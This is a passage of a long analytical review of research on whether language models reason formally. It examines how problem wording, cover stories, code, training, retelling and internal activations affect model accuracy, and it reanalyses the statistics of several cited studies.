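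Chance explains only a small part of this. In a smaller test with three of the models, two runs on the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while runs on different wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between wordings fell to 6.7%. The models evidently gave consistent advice when given both probabilities, but did not reliably work out the second from the first.

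Reasoning models may be less affected, but the evidence conflicts. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording in risky choices, while reasoning models largely were not. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their advice in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases. The tasks may explain the difference. Nearly all the changes in advice involved the answer "uncertain", which a model can't give when it must choose between two options.

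## Whether longer reasoning, code, retelling or training removes the differences

A model can go wrong at several points between reading a story and giving an answer, and each remedy acts at a different point. Longer reasoning gives the model more steps in which to set up and solve the problem. With code, the model writes a program that does the calculation. Retelling changes the text before the model starts. Training changes how the model handles a whole class of problems.

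### Longer reasoning

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested whether longer reasoning improves the steps that two problems share. They built 144 pairs of science problems. The problems in each pair come from different sciences and should need the same steps but different facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second problem of each pair, and three models, including Sonnet, judged the results and accepted about half.

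The study makes five comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one. Two of them use the same model (Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with its reasoning mode on and off, and the other three use different models, such as o3-mini and GPT-4o mini. Over the five comparisons, there were 69 pairs in which the reasoning model solved at least one problem that the standard one did not. In 63 of those pairs, this was true of only one of the two problems.

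Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning would help with both problems in a pair. They therefore attribute the 63 gains on only one problem in a pair (91.3%, 95% confidence interval 82.3% to 96.0%) to better recall of facts. They conclude that longer reasoning on short science problems is mainly "extended knowledge retrieval".

The ratio is weak evidence for this because gains were rare. Suppose each problem shows a gain with probability *g*, independently of its partner. Exactly one problem in a pair then shows a gain with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*), and both do with probability *g*². Among pairs with any gain, the expected share of one-sided gains is

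2*g*(1 − *g*) / (2*g*(1 − *g*) + *g*²) = 2(1 − *g*) / (2 − *g*)

There were 75 gains in 1,440 chances, so *g* is about 0.05 and the expected share is about 97%. Gains scattered at random, with no connection to facts, would therefore look even more one-sided than the real ones. If gains were independent, calculating separately for each comparison gives about two expected pairs in total with gains on both problems, but there were six. The excess suggests that paired problems share something that longer reasoning helps with, although it might only be a similar level of difficulty. Six is also a small number, and four of the six pairs come from the comparison between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

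Many of the gains could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems only with reasoning on and 20 only with it off. For Gemini, the numbers were 8 and 9. If longer reasoning brought no overall benefit, there is none to attribute to facts or structure.

The "off" setting did not remove reasoning either, because the prompt told the models to think step by step in both modes. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared 20 pairs of responses and found the final responses about equally long. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports the same tendency in six other model comparisons. Switching off the thinking mode suppressed visible reasoning well for true-or-false questions but less well for open-ended ones, and a step-by-step prompt could bring it back.

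The pairs are also not isomorphic in the strict sense. One problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres. Its partner asks for the acidity of a weak acid with concentration *C* = 0.10 and dissociation constant *K* = 0.000018:

pressure = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atmosphere
pH = −log₁₀ √(*KC*) ≈ 2.9

In both problems, the solver recalls a formula, inserts the values and calculates. But the gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. Swapping corresponding parts therefore can't turn one solution into the other, and a model might improve only on the acid problem because its arithmetic is harder.

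Another published pair has a wrong answer in its key. Both problems require finding the probability that a sample average falls in a certain range, and the key lists 0.6247 for both. That is correct for the first, but the answer to the second is about 0.878. A model that solves both correctly is marked wrong on the second and can show a gain only on the first, so errors like this inflate the share of one-sided gains. The two problems also require the same statistics, although the pairs are supposed to require different knowledge.

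*Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on stories. The researchers tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on programming and cybersecurity challenges. For each challenge, a model wrote 30 versions with new themes and wording. In one programming problem, tiling a royal causeway became painting an interstellar vessel. Experts removed the versions that were not equivalent to the original, and the model attempted each remaining one 50 times.

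Success rates differed between versions by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0005 in every case). In a further test with 25 versions of one programming problem, the success rate averaged 60%. A one-sentence hint raised it to 68% and a step-by-step guide to 87%, but success rates were higher on some versions without help than on others with it. Longer reasoning therefore did not remove the differences between versions for these models. The main test used only one challenge per model in each field, chosen because the model sometimes solved it and sometimes failed, so it cannot show how common such large differences are.

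### Code

A model that writes code can leave the arithmetic to the computer, but it still has to turn the story into mathematics. GPT-4o scored lower on optimisation problems told as everyday stories even when it wrote solver code, and Nath and colleagues found that code did not consistently narrow the gaps between stories and equations.

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, compared code with a chain of thought on many more problems, 1,121 from GSM8K and 268 from MATH, with about six variants of each. The variants, which they call isomorphic, change the numbers and keep the story, so we can learn little from the results about cover stories.

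The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K problems in percent. The gap is the difference between the originals and the average over all variants.

| Model | Chain of thought: original | Variants | Gap | Code: original | Variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 72.5 | 19.5 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 44.6 | 17.3 | 57.6 | 49.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 | 81.1 | 17.9 | 97.0 | 83.5 | 13.5 |
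| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 24.7 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 | 72.6 | 24.7 | 94.6 | 80.1 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 | 73.8 | 23.2 | 96.8 | 77.0 | 19.8 |

Code narrowed the gap for all six models. For five of them, accuracy on the variants rose by 2 to 8 points, so arithmetic errors probably caused part of the original gap. But every model also did worse on the originals with code, which narrows the gap without making the model more reliable. Qwen3-8B is the extreme case, with a much smaller gap but lower accuracy on both the originals and the variants.

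The last three models in the table are reasoning models, and with a chain of thought they had larger gaps than the other three. This is only weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't remove the gaps, because the models differ in other ways and had to finish within 2,048 tokens.

Many of the remaining errors came from programs that ran successfully but used the wrong logic. Rounding was a common problem. Suppose 30 pupils travel in minibuses with 10 seats. A program that divides the number of pupils by 10 correctly answers 3. With 32 pupils it answers 3.2, although they need 4 minibuses. The program already lacked a rounding step in the original problem, but this didn't affect the answer because 30 is divisible by 10.

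More seriously, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants. Even a perfect model would therefore show gaps of about 8 and 17 points. They say that removing these variants changes the gaps only modestly, but they do not give the filtered figures.

That reply is surprising. If Llama-3.1-8B was marked wrong on all of the faulty variants, removing them would raise its accuracy with code on the GSM8K variants from 75.7% to about 82%, and cut the gap from 13 points to about 7. The change could be modest only if Llama often gave the same wrong answer as the answer key. This is possible where Llama and the key both omitted the rounding, but readers cannot check without the figures.

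### Training

Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems with Python solutions. One version of the training kept the names and numbers in the problems, and the other replaced them with labelled variables such as "alice_books", which should encourage a model to learn the structure. The two versions had almost the same effect.

After Llama was trained with the labelled variables, its accuracy gap on GSM8K fell only slightly, from 14.4 to 13.7 points. But the number of problems it solved in the original form and failed in at least one variant fell from 431 to 212.

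Both can happen because the two measures count errors differently. Suppose a model solves ten original problems, each of which has six variants. If it fails one variant of each of six problems, or all six variants of a single problem, it gets 6 of the 60 variants wrong, and the accuracy gap is 10 points. But six problems have a new error in the first case and only one does in the second, so the model is much more consistent in the second case.

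The number of problems Llama failed in both the original and every variant rose from 20 to 48, and the number Mistral failed in this way rose from 158 to 203. Zhou and colleagues call the result "consistency without correctness" and say the models "learn to fail the same way".

Consistency and correctness can clearly change separately, but training improved both in Llama and Mistral. Accuracy on the variants rose from 69.2% to 74.6% for Llama and from 49.6% to 53.7% for Mistral. Llama's two headline results also use different scoring. The researchers automatically rounded answers for the error counts but not for the accuracy gap. Without rounding, the number of problems with a new error still fell, from 569 to 348. With rounding, the gap fell by almost a third, from about 7.6 to 5.2 points, assuming that rounding leaves the scores on the originals unchanged.

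The training brought little benefit outside the tasks it covered. When Llama reasoned in words instead of code, the number of problems with a new error fell only from 611 to 584. On MATH, which the training did not include, its accuracy dropped slightly and its gap stayed at about 20 points. The training seems to have taught the models to write better programs for one kind of school problem.

Other training has helped more. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gives models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in every paraphrase rose from 26% before training on reasoning to 84% at the end. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 33% to 87%. DSMath-7B improved from 5% to 21% after training on worked solutions, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, then brought no further gain.

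Part of this improvement follows from higher accuracy alone, because a model that gets better at mathematics will look more robust on this measure. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, whatever the wording. It has a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts, and an 18% chance of doing so for all three paraphrases. If it solves the problem in 30% of attempts, the chance for all three is 99%.

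A developer can also reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains systems that look up documents before answering, and rewards them for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. Accuracy rose too, even when the training did not use the correct answers. The paper's explanation is that a model is less likely to repeat an invented answer than a true one. But some answers became consistently wrong, because a reward for agreement favours any shared answer.

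*AbstRaL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to turn the story into a formal problem by replacing its details with abstract symbols. A symbolic solver then computes the answer. The derivation stays the same when the numbers change. This is close to the formal procedure that would make the story irrelevant, but the paper tests the method on new numbers and distracting additions, not on new stories.

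### Retelling a problem before solving it

A user can also change the problem's wording instead of the model, for example by making the story more formal. A request to formalise seems to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol with the misleading laboratory records.

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly, with eight models on problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem in several ways without seeing the answer. Some rewrites listed the intermediate goals, some presented the task as a different type of reasoning, and some removed incidental detail. The most abstract versions contained little but symbols. Automatic checks and human reviewers looked for changes in meaning.

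Accuracy on the original wording ranged from 44% to 64%. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if the original or any rewrite produced the correct answer, accuracy rose to between 80% and 86%, an average gain of 27.6 points. Extra attempts at the original wording, or plain paraphrases, raised accuracy much less. But choosing the best version in this way requires knowing the answer.

Choosing a rewrite in advance is much harder. When GPT-4o chose one based only on the problem's text, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues based a fixed rule on the kinds of rewrite that had helped with one set of problems, and applied it to another set. It raised accuracy by 11.0 points on the problems it selected for rewriting. The gain over all problems is smaller because the rule left the others unchanged.

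Retelling can also go the other way, from a terse problem to a story. In *CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model retell 100 programming problems as engaging stories, keeping the examples and technical constraints. Nine models had one attempt at each problem. In the overall results, the stories raised eight models' accuracy by 2 to 26 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 27 points.

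The results by difficulty give a different picture. There were 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, so the overall accuracy is easy to recalculate:

| Model | Original problems | Stories, as reported | Stories, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 63.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88% | 91.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 90.4% | 80% |
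| DeepSeek-7B | 71% | 83.0% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | 79.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 70.5% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 57.7% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 44.7% | 22% |

In the recalculated figures, the stories lowered accuracy for seven models and raised it for two. The reported figures cannot be shares of 100 problems, because they are not whole percentages. They may be based on individual tests within each problem, which would make comparing them with the original scores misleading.

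Claude 3.7 Sonnet does badly on the stories in both columns. Roh and colleagues noticed that its code for altered problems was often simpler and lacked its usual explanatory comments. But its accuracy also fell by 27 points when only the examples in a problem changed, so the story may not be the cause. A model, rather than a person, rated how well the stories preserved the original logic, and some may have left out something the solver needed.

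### Stories and repeated attempts

*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) reports the best results for stories. A model first chooses a suitable type of algorithm and a genre, such as fantasy adventure or mathematical mystery, then writes a story that contains the task, the constraints and the examples. It writes five stories for each problem. A solver writes one program from each story alone and one from the story with the original text attached. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten programs passes all the tests. The baseline is ten attempts at the original text.

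Jang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.7% for 11 models, which is about 7 percentage points. On difficult problems from the competition website Codeforces, average accuracy rose from 27% to 36%.

The stories did no better than the original text with one to about four attempts, and their advantage appeared only with more. The comparison also favours the stories. Five different stories gave the solvers varied prompts, but ten programs for the same original text were probably very similar, because the solvers wrote code at a low temperature of 0.2. For the eight open models, going from five attempts to ten raised accuracy on the easiest test only from 80.7% to 81.3%.

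Variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because ordinary paraphrases helped much less. For the open models, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories and chose the algorithm, and it may have passed on part of the solution. Most of the gain remained when the algorithm and genre were left out of the method, but Gemini still wrote the text. When Jang and colleagues required unsuitable genres, such as a tax return or a gravestone inscription, accuracy was lower than with the normal stories.

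Newer models gain little from stories. Given five attempts at each of 175 problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved one more problem with stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 three more and GPT-5.4 mini four more.

Different stories can raise the chance of at least one success even if none of them is easier on average. Suppose that a model has these chances of solving two problems, each told as two stories:

| | Story A | Story B |
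|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Problem 2 | 0% | 80% |

Both stories have an average success rate of 40%. With two attempts at story A, the model has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of solving problem 1 at least once but no chance of solving problem 2, so the average is 48%. With one attempt at each story, it has an 80% chance of solving each problem, so the average is 80%. A second attempt at story A adds little because the model usually solves problem 1 on the first attempt and never solves problem 2 when it is told as story A.

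Dalal and colleagues base their method on this effect. A model writes several re-themed versions of a problem and attempts each one once. In their mathematical argument, they assume that a retelling changes the success rate at random, for example by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, while keeping it between 0% and 100%. If the model never solves the original problem, a retelling cannot lower its success rate. In this example, half of the retellings still have a 0% success rate and the other half average 10%, so the overall average is 5%. The probability of at least one success in ten retellings is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

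At the other extreme, retelling a problem that the model always solves lowers its success rate to 95%, but ten attempts are still almost certain to include a success. The gain on hard problems therefore outweighs the loss on easy ones. This argument assumes that retelling can help the model solve hard problems, which it can't do when a problem is beyond the model's ability.

The results on 60 competition-level programming problems were more modest:

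| Model and problems | One attempt, same text | One attempt, retold | 20 attempts, same text | 20 attempts, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published | 29.8% | 26.5% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, published | 57.1% | 55.3% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new | 26.2% | 26.5% | 42.7% | 48.2% |
| o3-mini, new | 56.4% | 55.3% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

For the "new" problems, Dalal and colleagues replaced each published text with one of its retellings, so that the models could not have memorized it. The method's gain was then larger, up to 5.4 points for Claude. However, they estimated the success rate for the repeated text from only 20 attempts per problem, and the rate for the retellings from 24 times as many. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 2%, all 20 attempts fail about two times in three, and the estimated chance of success in any number of attempts is then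 zero. This makes the repeated text look worse than it is and could account for part of the larger gain.

All of these methods use the differences between tellings without removing them, and they need a way to recognise a correct answer. Programming problems often come with tests for this. For an optimisation problem like the teacher's, a program can discard any grouping that puts friends together and keep the remaining one with the fewest groups, though this doesn't show whether a better one exists.

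Many questions have no such check, and the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) combines this with retelling. The method keeps the majority answer if a model's repeated answers to a problem are stable, and otherwise has the model rewrite the problem and try again. This avoids rewriting every problem, but if a model gives the same wrong answer each time, the method treats the answer as stable and doesn't rewrite the problem.

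## What the differences show about formal reasoning

Many of the studies above support the argument that language models must rely on surface features instead of reasoning formally, because a formal reasoner would do equally well on isomorphic problems and language models do not.

The first premise holds only for a solver that translates every version of a problem into mathematics correctly. A mathematician who misreads one story in ten, but never makes a mistake once a problem is set up, will do worse on stories than on equations, yet we wouldn't conclude that they cannot reason formally. The premise also assumes that the story adds no relevant information and that the solver has enough time for both versions.

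The second premise is true of some models on some problems. Changing the setting of school problems made no difference to o3's results, and disguising the names in planning problems made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Claude Opus 5 did far worse on the problems about 12 laboratories when the biology was misleading.

If a model's accuracy differs between versions of the same problem by more than chance would explain, something in the text other than the formal problem affected its answers. This does not show that the model ignored the problem's structure, let alone that it cannot reason formally. Equal accuracy would not prove that it can reason formally either, because training can make a model's errors more uniform without making its answers correct.

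### Separating formalisation from solving

A simple formula helps to locate the failure. Let *f* be the chance that a model formalises a problem correctly, *s* the chance that it then solves the problem, and *g* the chance that it gives the right answer despite a wrong formalisation. Then

accuracy = *fs* + (1 − *f*)*g*

In the test by Zeevi and colleagues, Opus 5 solved 96% of the problems when it received the constraints directly, which suggests that *s* is about 0.96. A lucky guess among 4,096 possible answers is very unlikely, so *g* might be close to 0. On these assumptions, *f* is the accuracy divided by 0.96. It comes to 0.27 / 0.96 ≈ 0.28 with misleading biology and 0.79 / 0.96 ≈ 0.82 with neutral biology. The same calculation for all the prose versions gives these estimates of *f*:

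| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol (*s* = 0.90) | Claude Opus 5 (*s* = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology favours the runner-up | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Biology neutral | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Favours the runner-up, asked to formalise | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Favours the runner-up, asked to formalise and told of pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 |

These estimates attribute the whole effect of the biology to formalisation only because *s* is held constant. Opus 5 might instead have set up the problem correctly, found the right answer and then rejected it as bad biology. If it formalised the problem correctly 82% of the time in both versions, *s* would have to fall from 0.96 to 0.33 when the biology was misleading. Zeevi and colleagues recorded only the final answers, so their data fit either explanation.

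*g* is not exactly 0 either, because some mistakes in formalisation are harmless. The correct answer satisfies 23 constraints and the runner-up 22. If a model overlooks a constraint that both satisfy, the correct answer still satisfies more of the rest, 22 against 21. If *g* were 0.2 in both versions, the estimates of *f* would be 0.09 and 0.78, so the estimated effect of the biology on formalisation would be even larger.

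On questions with two possible answers, *g* matters much more. Suppose a model never formalises a syllogism, so *f* = 0, and judges each argument only by whether its conclusion is believable. It will score 100% on syllogisms where believability and validity agree, without using any logic, and 0% on those where they conflict.

A high *g* can also hide differences in formalisation. If two tellings have the same *s* and *g*, their accuracy differs by (*f*₁ − *f*₂)(*s* − *g*). With *s* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, a 20-point difference in formalisation produces only a 10-point difference in accuracy.

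### Recall of familiar solutions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make the argument that models recite in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks and changed a condition that people normally take for granted, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 14 + 25 = 39. In base 9, 4 + 5 makes one nine to carry and no units left over, so the answer is 40. The two sums are not isomorphic, because their answers differ, but both can be solved by adding columns and carrying. A model that had learned this general method should do about equally well in both bases.

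GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 generally did worse under the changed conditions, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood the change. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so it did not fail just because it ignored the instructions.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with a popular one. We would expect these results if the models relied on recall, although Wu and colleagues could only assume how often each condition appears in the training data. They also found that accuracy under normal and changed conditions tended to rise and fall together, which suggests some transferable skill. They conclude that reasoning and reciting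 can coexist.

If models rely on recall, moving a problem to a new setting should also *raise* accuracy when the problem resembles a famous one with a different answer, because the new wording no longer prompts the wrong solution. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using simplified versions of well-known puzzles.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. A simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon. A third version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams by the same rule. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off and all become Chelsea fans.

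On 64 such problems, all nine models did better when the simplified puzzle had a new setting. The gains ranged from 5 points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o. Each gain is small for a set of this size, and the language models that rewrote the puzzles may also have made them clearer. But we would not expect every model to improve if the cause were ordinary misreading or chance. The written solutions also suggest that models were recalling the original puzzles. Of o1's 97 answers to simplified puzzles, 22 were wrong and followed the solution to the original almost exactly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar errors from 11 models on altered versions of 25 famous logic puzzles.

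However, a model can recall a method as well as a text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing text almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording changes little. A model that remembers a method for graph colouring and applies it correctly to a new network, much as a person who learned the method at university would, is not memorising in this sense.

### Failed formalisation, prior knowledge and noise

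Recall cannot easily explain the errors that Opus 5 made with neutral biology. The problems were newly generated, so Opus 5 had no published solution to remember, and the biology no longer favoured the runner-up. Opus 5 still solved eight fewer problems than when it received the constraints directly, a difference that is statistically significant under McNemar's test however the individual answers were paired. It gave the runner-up in only one of its ten failures. The other nine were different wrong answers, unusable answers or timeouts, roughly as one would expect if Opus 5 sometimes extracted the wrong constraints from the prose.

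Duchnowski and colleagues found further evidence of failed formalisation. GPT-4o did 37 points worse on routing stories even when an exact solver did the calculation. Formalisation here includes writing a program that runs. Recall may also contribute, because GPT-4o could have seen many programs for the textbook problem and few for seating diplomats. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may formalise the textbook version correctly by remembering how others did it.

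In other cases, the model may be using prior knowledge sensibly because the text leaves something open. The misleading biology is a strong example. Suppose a biologist thinks each textbook result is only twice as likely to be right as wrong. The runner-up fits the textbook in at least about eight more experiments than the correct answer does, which favours it by a factor of 2⁸ = 256 if the experiments are independent. The runner-up breaks one more constraint, but the biologist should still prefer it unless the odds against an extra faulty comparison are longer than 256 to 1.

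The runner-up is still wrong under the rules of the test, but the calculation shows why a model trained on scientific text might have learned to give biology so much weight.

If a model is reasonably filling a gap in the text, closing the gap should remove the effect without any help with the mathematics. This happened in two of the earlier tests. Extra sentences in arithmetic problems did almost no harm when they were clearly irrelevant, and advice worded as gains or losses became much more consistent when the prompt stated both probabilities. A model distracted by extra text should also have done worse with the clearly irrelevant sentences.

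If the differences were only noise, answers would change no more often between tellings than between repeated runs or paraphrases. *Framing Matters* (2026) tested three ways of rewording decision problems, and only one fit this prediction. Making the narrative more vivid changed answers about as often as paraphrasing did. But narration coloured by values changed answers 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing, and a framing called "temporal slice" changed them 9 points more often. The pattern was the same in all six model families. Noise therefore explains the vividness result but not the other two, although an average difference near zero could hide opposite effects on different problems.

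### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. With an open model, researchers can record the activations and see whether they differ between two tellings of the same problem.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and 36.4% with English words. They identified the 1% of internal units that mattered most for sums in digits. A model was more likely to solve a sum in words if it relied on the same units.

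This is only a correlation. The model might use those units less on harder sums and get those sums wrong for some unrelated reason. To test for a cause, researchers intervene, usually by activation patching. They run the model on one text and store some of its activations, then run it on a second text and overwrite the corresponding activations with the stored ones. The second text stays the same, so if the answer changes, the copied activations caused the change. De Varda and colleagues confirmed their result with such a test.

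*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the activations copied in patching may carry several kinds of information at once, or put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. Patching experiments therefore need a control. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested 42 questions about cause and effect for which Qwen2.5-7B had given the wrong yes-or-no answer. Copying activations from a matched question corrected 57.1% of the answers, but copying them from a random question corrected 31.0%. Without the control, the effect of using a matched question would have looked about twice as large as it was.

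#### Validity and believability

Similar methods show how the content effect can arise. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 1,280 syllogisms. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B recognised all the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

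Researchers averaged a model's activations for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gives a direction in activation space that represents validity for that model. They found a direction for whether a statement is true in the real world in the same way.

They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In their two main models, the similarity between validity and truth was 0.48 to 0.64. The similarity between validity and two unrelated yes-or-no judgments, including whether a request is harmless, was close to zero, so the overlap between validity and truth is not just a general tendency towards positive answers.

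In some of the later layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction while the model judged an argument reversed most of its verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed its verdicts on truth. This shows that a signal for believability can directly change the model's verdict on logic. A correlation alone would not show this, because the model could represent the two judgments in similar ways but keep them separate when it answers.

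But models can avoid the mistake despite the overlap. With a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 35 points to 10, and the reasoning model Qwen3-14B's fell from 21 to 1. Across all the models, the two directions were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one. Writing out the steps apparently let the models reach sounder verdicts even though they still represented validity and truth similarly.

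#### Exchanging activations between wordings

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same multiple-choice questions with two different prompts. One prompt asked which option was correct, and the other asked which were incorrect. Each prompt ended with an added token that had no meaning. They swapped the activations at this token between the two prompts, only in the middle layers.

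The exchange changed some of the models' answers and made their answers to the two wordings agree more often. On questions from 17 subjects, the published accuracies and overlaps imply that the share GLM-4-9B answered correctly in only one of the wordings fell from 21% to 17% after the exchange. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell only from 18.3% to 17.6%.

Inserting the token without exchanging activations made almost no difference to accuracy, and replacing the exchanged activations with random numbers disrupted the models' responses much more, so the content of the activations mattered. But accuracy rose whichever wording supplied the activations. If one wording simply produced a better understanding of the question, the exchange should have helped in one direction and hurt in the other. The results show that wording changes the activations in a way that affects answers, but not that one wording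 leads to a better formalisation.

Smaller changes of wording can also have different effects inside different models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names or number formats in 677 school problems, for example writing "$5" as "5 dollars". For each model, they then took 60 problems where the change had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and copied activations from the model's run on the original version into its run on the changed version. This repaired 43 of the 60 answers for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the failure is localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models.

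The Llama result is less clear than it looks. In 46 of the 60 cases, there was at least one layer where switching off one component in that layer alone also restored the correct answer. Many of these answers may have been so close to changing that almost any disturbance could change them. A random control like the one in *Causal Tongue-Tie* would help to test this.

An intervention can also move a model towards an error without changing its answer. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, researchers copied average activations from wrong answers into correct runs of a Llama model. This weakened the model's preference for the right sign, but none of the 130 answers changed.

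#### Choosing the wrong operations

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, come closest to observing formalisation. In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. To find her daily earnings, the solver has to strip away the story, choose the operations, fill in the numbers and calculate (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18.

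Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, showed signs of the same sequence. By layer 22, a simple readout could no longer detect names and objects from the story in the activations just before the answer. Patching suggested that the model had determined the operations by layer 36, and the numbers appeared at layer 40. This is evidence that the model builds something like an abstract version of the problem, although story details could remain in a form that the readout missed.

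They then added a distracting sentence to the problems. When the model failed, they replaced its activations for the problem text with those from a version that had a harmless sentence instead. In the early layers, this amounts to replacing the text. The replacement had its full effect up to layer 22 and almost none by layer 36. The distraction had therefore caused the error while the model was choosing the operations, before it filled in the numbers or calculated.

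Doubling the output of 134 attention heads, small components that move information between words, corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19%. When the researchers switched off the full set of 297 heads they had identified, the model failed almost all the problems it normally solved. Annotators who did not know which heads were off attributed 91% of a sample of these failures to wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when random heads were off.

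In the formula, the distraction lowered *f* rather than *s*. But the distraction was an extra sentence, not a new cover story, and the detailed interventions were on one model. Outside researchers can't repeat those interventions on closed models such as Claude Opus 5, because they can't access the activations.

### People are inconsistent too

People and models differ clearly on small sums. De Varda and colleagues point out that anyone who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five". But on harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi and Wason's selection task, people's performance also depends on the story. We still credit people with reasoning, so inconsistency alone does not show that a model lacks it.

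This does not mean that models reason as people do. We credit people with reasoning partly because they can learn to do better. With practice, people solved every version of the Tower of Hanoi at about the same speed. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people can adapt to unfamiliar conditions, though they may need extra time. The comparable evidence for models is mixed. A chain of thought nearly removed the content effect in Qwen3-14B, but o3-mini's success on programming problems still depended on how the problems were told.

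Models and people can also be similarly inconsistent for different reasons. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick. On real riddles, 57.6% of people's errors came from taking the question too literally, and most of the rest involved the right approach but the wrong answer. A person's failure on one version of a problem is therefore poor evidence about why a model fails on another.

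For someone who needs a correct timetable or budget, human inconsistency is no excuse anyway, because an exact solver would not share it.

### Proofs of open theorems

AI systems now prove major theorems that had been open for decades. No one had published these proofs, so the systems cannot have recited them, although they may have combined known methods. This rules out the claim that language models are generally unable to reason formally. Earlier studies that concluded this from failures on school problems may have been right about the models they tested, but they were wrong to extend the conclusion to language models in general.

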